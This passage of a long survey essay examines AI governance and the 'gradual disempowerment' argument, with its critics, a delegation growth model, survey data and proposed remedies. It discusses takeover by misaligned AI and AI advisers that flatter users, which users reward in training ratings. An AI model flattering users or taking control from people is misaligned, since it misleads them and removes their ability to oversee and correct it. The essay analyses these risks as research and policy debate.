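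### Whether the public has agreed to any of this

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, objects that most people have no idea what AI companies intend. They think of OpenAI and Anthropic as makers of a consumer product, while the companies put more and more effort into automating their own research. She expects the human role to shrink to reading AI-written reports on AI-run experiments. There would be too many agents for people to watch. She is convinced that the public would try to stop this if they understood it.

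The companies can reply that they published these plans on their own websites, which Piper quotes. They can add that voters elected an administration which, as Chan and Huamani report, has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Both points are true, but few people voted on this question, and nobody outside the United States had a vote. A poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025 found that 64 percent of American adults wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never built. The institute campaigns for such limits, and people often tell pollsters they want things they would not give up much to get, but the figure is still hard to read as consent.

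Karpf asks why the head of the company winning the race should set its pace. He shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom and concludes that governments have to change the incentives. Anthropic's lead does give it an interest in the rules. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, though the leader also gives up the most by slowing down.

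### The danger of a strong authority

An authority strong enough to enforce a ban at every AI laboratory in the world could use that power for other purposes. It would know where the advanced chips were and what they were computing. Its leaders could exempt their own military, favour friendly companies or keep the ban in place after the reason for it had gone. Most people would then have no more influence over AI than they have now, and perhaps less, since they could no longer turn to a competitor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

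Bostrom has made the best-known case on the other side. A singleton, meaning a single world power without rivals, could stop anyone from using a technology that threatened everybody. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concludes that if some invention let a small group destroy civilisation, the world could protect itself reliably only with very effective policing and strong global governance. It also acknowledges the drawbacks, which include extensive surveillance and the risk that a bad government could entrench itself. A singleton's mistake would apply everywhere, and it might last because people would have no better state to escape to or copy.

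An authority need not hold all six roles, so the choice is less stark than that. One that could check and stop but could not build AI itself would have less to gain from abusing its position. A separate court could hear appeals, and the mandate could lapse unless members renewed it. In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, mainly inspects and reports, leaving enforcement to the UN Security Council. Some countries have still acquired nuclear weapons since then, but few people fear that the agency will rule the world.

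The risks of a central world authority also need to be compared with those of current arrangements. At Anthropic, two people make the final decision on most risk reports, and the founders hold most of the votes. Rejecting a world authority would not return that influence to the public.

### Whether ordinary regulation is enough

Some critics think AI building its successors is not a threshold that needs a special authority. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 to prevent runaway AI, and that three years later humanity had survived and American unemployment was 4.3 percent. It regards Anthropic's June proposal as the same alarm in more reasonable language.

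Failed alarms are a good reason to ask for better evidence next time. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the models of 2023 could not do AI research, and METR has since found a real acceleration, most of it probably due to AI. The critics could accept that finding and still doubt the danger, because the better models that faster research produces still have to work in hospitals, offices and factories, where change is slow and existing law applies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue along these lines that governments should make society more resilient to failures and misuse, and avoid drastic measures based on speculation about superintelligence.

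Regulators usually learn from accidents. American regulators could safely do so after the stock market crash of May 2010 because the damage was brief and mostly reversible. If mistakes in self-improving AI are as easy to notice and undo, building a global authority to prevent them would be wasteful and perhaps dangerous. But if a flawed model can pass its flaw to its successors before anybody notices, the first serious accident may come too late to learn from. Researchers could test this on a small scale by planting a harmless flaw in a model, letting agents build several generations from it, and seeing how long human reviewers take to find the flaw and whether they can still remove it.

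## The argument that people will lose influence gradually

Every proposal for controlling AI that builds its successors assumes that governments and voters will still have enough influence to enforce it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper released in January 2025 and later published by a leading machine learning conference. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system ever tries to take it from them. The loss would come from many decisions to let AI do something that a person used to do, and most of those decisions would be sensible for whoever made them. Unlike the crash of 2010 or the war in Iran, this is a forecast, and the evidence for it is indirect.

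### Six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* divides the argument into six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today.
2. They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and because the systems need human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI systems may win key roles partly because they pursue the goals they are given more ruthlessly than people would, which makes the problem worse.
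5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, as when rich companies sway a government.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The second claim contains the main idea. People have explicit influence when they vote or decide what to buy. They have implicit influence when an institution has to treat them tolerably because it can't run without them. A mine owner who needs 500 miners has to keep them alive and willing to come back, even if none of them can vote. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit summarises the argument by saying that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it. He expects economies and states to serve people less once human thinking stops being useful.

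*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects to the first claim, arguing that today's institutions may serve people too poorly to support the rest of the argument. 80,000 Hours concedes that these institutions produce wars and pollution, but points out that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The argument could still hold if much of this criticism is right, because it only requires institutions to serve people better now than they would if they no longer needed people. The criticism is a bigger problem for the remedies, since most of them rely on the same institutions to notice a problem and correct it.

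### The economy, the state and culture

Companies need workers and customers. If AI does a job for less than a person needs to live on, companies stop hiring people for it, and those who lived on wages have less to spend. Companies then make things for whoever still has money. Executives may lose influence too. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. After that, the board still authorises every plan, but it can't safely reject the AI's advice.

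Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In an army of machines, there might be nobody to refuse such an order. A government's dependence on taxes can also give its citizens influence. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work, and often give those citizens little say. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies could come to resemble them, but it would not have to. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

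Until now, people have produced nearly all culture as well as consumed it. A custom that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of the songs, news and arguments, and other AI systems select which ones to spread, ideas can flourish even if they do people no good.

These changes could reinforce one another. Citizens without wages have less to bargain with, a government that doesn't depend on their work has less reason to protect their incomes, and the culture might persuade them that nothing is wrong.

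### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described an earlier version of this process. He imagined people who copy their minds into computers and then start to outsource mental skills. A person might rent arithmetic from one company and language from another, and finally hire an "executive-module" to make decisions about her private life. Anyone who preferred to keep thinking for herself would be like a hobbyist who knits her own cardigans. She would be less efficient than the others and would lose out over time. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it.

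Bostrom presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction, to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. He distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. In one, people lose their resources to rivals and die out. In the other, they keep what they have but own a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth. He doubted that they could remain safe for long in the second case, and thought that only a singleton could prevent either outcome.

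Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that starts when companies and ministries replace staff with AI, which requires much less exotic technology than copying minds. They argue that this replacement matters even before anyone goes hungry, because institutions lose a reason to treat people well. They also treat the economy, the state and culture as connected, so a safeguard in one may fail because of a change in another.

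### How delegation spreads

A simple model shows how competition could gradually reduce people's influence. Suppose that some organisations delegate most of their decisions to AI and the rest don't. The delegators' growth rate is higher by *s*, so an *s* of 0.05 means about five percentage points a year. After *t* years, the ratio of the delegators' total size to that of the rest has multiplied by e^(st), where e is about 2.718.

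If delegators start with 1 percent of the economy, their odds are 1 to 99. To reach half the economy, those odds must grow 99-fold, to 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.05 gives about 92 years.

| Growth advantage (*s*) | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 240 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 0.05 | 48 years | 92 years | 184 years |
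| 0.5 | 5 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

The bottom row shows that if delegators grew no faster than anyone else, their share would stay at 1 percent. A government could achieve this with a high enough tax on the gains from delegation, or by requiring expensive enough human review, without having to ban anything or persuade anyone. Even a rule that only cut the advantage from 0.05 to 0.01 would delay the shift toward delegators by more than three centuries.

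Such a rule slows growth, however, so a state that adopts it falls behind states that don't. Suppose two states start with equal economies. One removes the advantage, while in the other everyone delegates and the economy grows five percentage points faster. After 44 years the cautious state has only a tenth of their combined output. With an advantage of 0.5, this takes a little over four years. The cautious state's companies may move abroad long before then, and its generals will notice what the other state can afford. This is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described, and it is why the remedy seems to need an agreement between states, which would have the same verification problems as an agreement to slow down AI.

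The model is crude. A real advantage would change over time, and delegation would spread faster because organisations copy successful rivals. More importantly, the model shows only that delegation spreads. If AI systems run a company exactly as its owners wish, the owners keep their influence even though they no longer do the work. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree mainly about whether that influence is likely to last.

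### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička made the most general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment remain technologically deterministic even though they discuss politics and culture at length. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would check it, and they depict "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

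People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off strikes, bans, new political parties or serious conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", and he therefore thinks the future could branch or reverse, whereas the gradual accounts describe a smooth course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

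The objection is right that the argument leaves out opposition. The scientists who called for a halt to mirror bacteria changed the course of a technology at least ten years before it could exist, and in the selection model a successful protest movement would appear as a lower value of *s*. But the charge of determinism fits Kulveit and colleagues less well than it fits Ellul, because in their account people make the decisions under pressure from rivals. It is also hard for a country to keep refusing a technology that others have adopted and can use against it, as Japan's rulers learned in 1853.

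Resistance also depends on the leverage people have from being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. People would therefore be most able to resist early on, when AI has done them little harm and they have the least reason to. Jedlička's mechanism can also work in the other direction, as in 1941, when a mistaken fear of a German bomb sped up work on an American one.

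### Owners, voters and advisers

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that human wages may disappear but asks why AI systems would end up with the money, since people own the factories, land and computers. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could copy the systems so cheaply that those wages might fall to the cost of running them, and a government could tax whatever was left.

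Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would let themselves lose control. A few dozen people lead the strongest states and AI companies. If developers have learned to make AI honest and obedient, each leader can ask an AI where events are heading and get a truthful answer, and there are few enough leaders to strike a deal. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

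Even if this reply is right, many people could lose their income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Full automation then raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to owners. People as a group are ten times richer, but anyone who owned nothing now has no income except what owners or the government choose to give. Davidson agrees, and he finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a small elite keeps it, without anyone in that elite having planned to seize power.

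Kulveit replied in the comments that income and influence can come apart. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what the taxes were and could spend the money, and now he has almost none. Kulveit added three further points:

- **Property.** Owners keep their wealth only as long as a state enforces their rights, so everything would come to rest on the state continuing to care about them.
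- **Office.** A government's AI systems could be loyal to the institution, in which case the officials above them would merely sign. Or they could be loyal to one person, such as a president, which would amount to a dictatorship.
- **Culture.** Money does not settle what the rich want. Kulveit says that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts for small payments have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer.

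Another participant answered that British kings first lost power by force. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state, and that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture.

The example of the king is weaker evidence than Kulveit wants that influence can fade peacefully, but it does show that a title can long outlast the power it once carried. By the counterfactual test, an owner steers a company only if it would act differently had she wanted something else. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors admitted to knowing very little about what the companies they owned shares in were doing. A critic answered that companies still do roughly what shareholders want, which is to make money for them.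 Both can be right. If AIs run the companies, how to spend her dividends might be the only thing left for a shareholder to decide.

The same critic asked what would stop a politician from winning on the complaint that everyone is starving while the state builds gold statues of AI gods. In a country with honest elections, probably nothing would. But elections also depend on officials who count the votes and soldiers who obey the winner, and people might hand those jobs over to AI. People also wouldn't be starving when they first began to lose influence. 80,000 Hours expects politicians to use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy, and voters whose services are improving have no reason to object.

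Truthful advisers would help only people who wanted to hear the truth. One participant proposed, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that gives people what they want can't supply wisdom they lack. If a president would rather not question a cherished belief, an adviser that respects his preferences won't challenge it. Davidson, trying to build the best case for the other side, similarly suggested that companies might stop selling truthful AI because it made them look bad, and then come to believe their own flattering models. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because companies need accurate answers wherever somebody can check them, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

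Davidson also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. This is reasonable if the growth advantage is small, but if it is 0.5, delegating organisations go from a tenth of the economy to nine-tenths in about nine years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and most of the duties on human oversight will not apply until December 2027, more than six years later.

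### Those who expect a sudden takeover

Many people who worry about AI expect misaligned systems to seize power deliberately, and some of them doubt that a gradual loss of influence would get far before that happened. Davidson is more concerned about power-seeking AI than about gradual loss, as were several participants in the online discussion. Another participant disagreed, and put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for a direct takeover once developers had taken precautions. These are personal guesses, with no record of past cases to test them against.

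A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between companies does. If AI systems already run the factories, the power grid and much of the army, a system attempting a takeover has less left to take, and people have fewer ways to stop it. Someone who expects a takeover therefore has a reason to care how much work people hand over to AI in the meantime.

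The disagreement matters more for the choice of remedy. Better training methods might prevent a takeover by making every AI system obedient, but they would not prevent a gradual loss of influence if it comes from competition among institutions whose AI systems are all obedient.

### What anyone has measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost influence in ordinary conversations. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarises chats without showing them to researchers. The software rated each conversation for three possibilities: that the user might come away with false beliefs about reality, let Claude make a moral judgement for them, or let it take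 a decision or action that ought to express their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships or how to live. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

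In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This result matters most for the wider argument, because companies use such ratings to train their models, and it supports the fear that people will reward advisers who don't serve them well.

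The study measures what individual conversations with one company's product could lead to, so it can't show that anyone has lost influence over society. A country could keep firm control of its institutions while many citizens let a chatbot make their romantic decisions, or lose that control even if every conversation were harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between harmful conversations and loss of control over institutions. Before people compete with AI systems working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. A team that works faster may win even if it expresses its human members' values less faithfully, and more of the world's work will then reflect nobody's values in particular.

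In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including the loss of human agency and autonomy, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They did not place the loss of agency and autonomy among the five most severe risks, but they gave every risk on the list more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it.

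| Related risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 17% | 7% |

These numbers are the panel's opinions. The experts study AI risks for a living, many had volunteered, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, neither of which measures a slow loss of influence, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale suits sudden harms better than gradual ones. Five years is also too short for most versions of the argument. The survey gives better evidence that the groups most responsible for preventing harm are not the most vulnerable to it. The experts thought that users and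 the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, while AI developers and governments were the most responsible for preventing them.

The third measure is labour's share of income, the part of an economy's output that goes to people for their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a share of about 54 percent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the world figure at a little over 52 percent in 2024, down from about 54 percent twenty years earlier.

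Most of the decline came before companies used AI on any scale, and economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. At the worldwide pace of the past two decades, wages would take about 650 years to disappear. The argument therefore holds only if AI speeds up the decline enormously, and a sharp fall over a few years would be strong evidence for it. The figure would still not measure influence over the state or culture, since pensioners earn no wages but vote more reliably than almost anyone.

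### If life went well anyway

Some people think that losing influence to AI could be good. Davidson writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that if AI were wiser and truly on their side, not handing it control could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision makers in such a world to a ten-year-old with the power to make big decisions. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, commented under Kulveit's (2025) post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that a peaceful loss of relative power could be a good thing. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it.

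To judge such cases, it helps to say exactly what people would be losing. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of loss:

- **Domination** means that somebody has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the team too, but with its consent and for its benefit, so the coach doesn't dominate it.
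- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good lives, because they can't get food and shelter, for instance, or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity no longer influences the shape of civilisation, whether through democracy, a dictator or any other process in which people play a central part.

One can happen without the others. For example, a well-fed population in a world run by AI systems would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales writes mainly about AI systems that seek power, and he thinks systems with modest, short-term goals would have little reason to take over the direction of civilisation. But he accepts that many such systems acting separately might together take it over without any of them aiming to, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. He leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, because it matters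 whether a cruel dictator or a democracy loses control.

The aristocrats' experience is only mildly reassuring. They lost power as a class, but they kept their votes, their legal rights and usually some land, and the people who replaced them had the same bodily needs. If institutions run by AI systems take power from humans, nothing guarantees that humans will keep their rights and property or that their successors will share their bodily needs.

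Influence also has practical value even when life is good. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that the system looking after people begins to drift away from what they need. Over a century, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 percent. If people can still correct the system, they lose only a few years to the drift, but otherwise they may lose all the years that follow. It is harder to say whether influence matters apart from this. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, holds that a person is unfree under a master who could interfere at will, even if the master is kind and never does. On this view a comfortable population can still be dominated, though someone who cares only about how lives go will not count this as a loss.

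Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, suggest that people may not need to control AI systems directly. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Having power over a thing doesn't guarantee this, since a farmer with a fine harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. In their account, being in control takes four things:

1. the ability to set goals and to change them later
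2. a working loop of observing the world, deciding and acting
3. enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
4. parts of the system whose goals don't pull against the overall one

A town council that lets an AI system run its waterworks can still control what it cares about, even if no member could say why a certain pump started at four in the morning. It keeps that control if it can change the quality standard, tests the water with its own instruments, has a second operator on call, and doesn't pay the first operator for something else, such as selling more water. If it can do none of this, it has lost control, even in a year when the water is excellent.

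The proposal shows that people could give up most of the work and much of the detail without losing the steering role. It doesn't show that they could do without that role, because the first condition, that people can change their goals and have the change take effect, amounts to that role. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This resembles the town of sixty weirs, where the river ran dry though no farmer controlled it.

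### The remedies and how far anyone has tried them

80,000 Hours lists the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose. People have tried some of them, mostly for other reasons and on a small scale.

| Remedy | What people have tried | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human and AI influence | Statistics on wages; the study by Sharma and colleagues | Any accepted measure for the state or culture |
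| Require human oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, mostly postponed | Evidence that people who approve decisions can still judge them |
| Tax income from AI progressively | South Korea cut a tax break for automation in 2017; the European Parliament rejected a robot tax that year | A tax large enough to remove the growth advantage |
| Build norms that support human agency | Voluntary pledges and public campaigns | Norms that hold when breaking them pays |
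| Strengthen democracy | Citizens' assemblies, such as Ireland's on abortion | A binding say over AI |
| Keep AI understandable | Research that explains parts of how models work | A full account of any leading model |
| Give people AI delegates that represent their interests | Agents that shop, book and write for their users | A test in politics or in bargaining with large companies |
| Align whole systems of people and AI | Early research | An agreed definition of success |

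Of the measures in the table, people have gone furthest with those that cost little, such as statistics and research. They have hardly begun on the tax, which would act most directly on the growth advantage. Weak human approval could even do harm, as Green argued, by making a system look safer than it is.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* discusses a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that gives a reason not to delay oversight rules. Sahoo argues that people delegate to machines because machines are faster, that people's skills then fade, and that resistance becomes harder the longer this goes on. If he is right and an oversight rule comes ten years late, there may be nobody left who can do the overseeing. Keeping some people in practice would cost money every year and have no visible benefit until they were needed.

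For the economic part, Davidson proposes that the government tax AI, give everyone some capital and require them by law to invest it and live on the returns, so that citizens would no longer depend on a yearly decision to support them. Alaska has tried something similar with oil since 1982, through a state fund that pays nearly every resident an annual dividend from its investments. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half. Residents sued, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do it. Alaska's dividend was part of the state budget, though, and under Davidson's plan people would own the capital themselves. A government could still take it, but only openly, and voters would know what they were losing.
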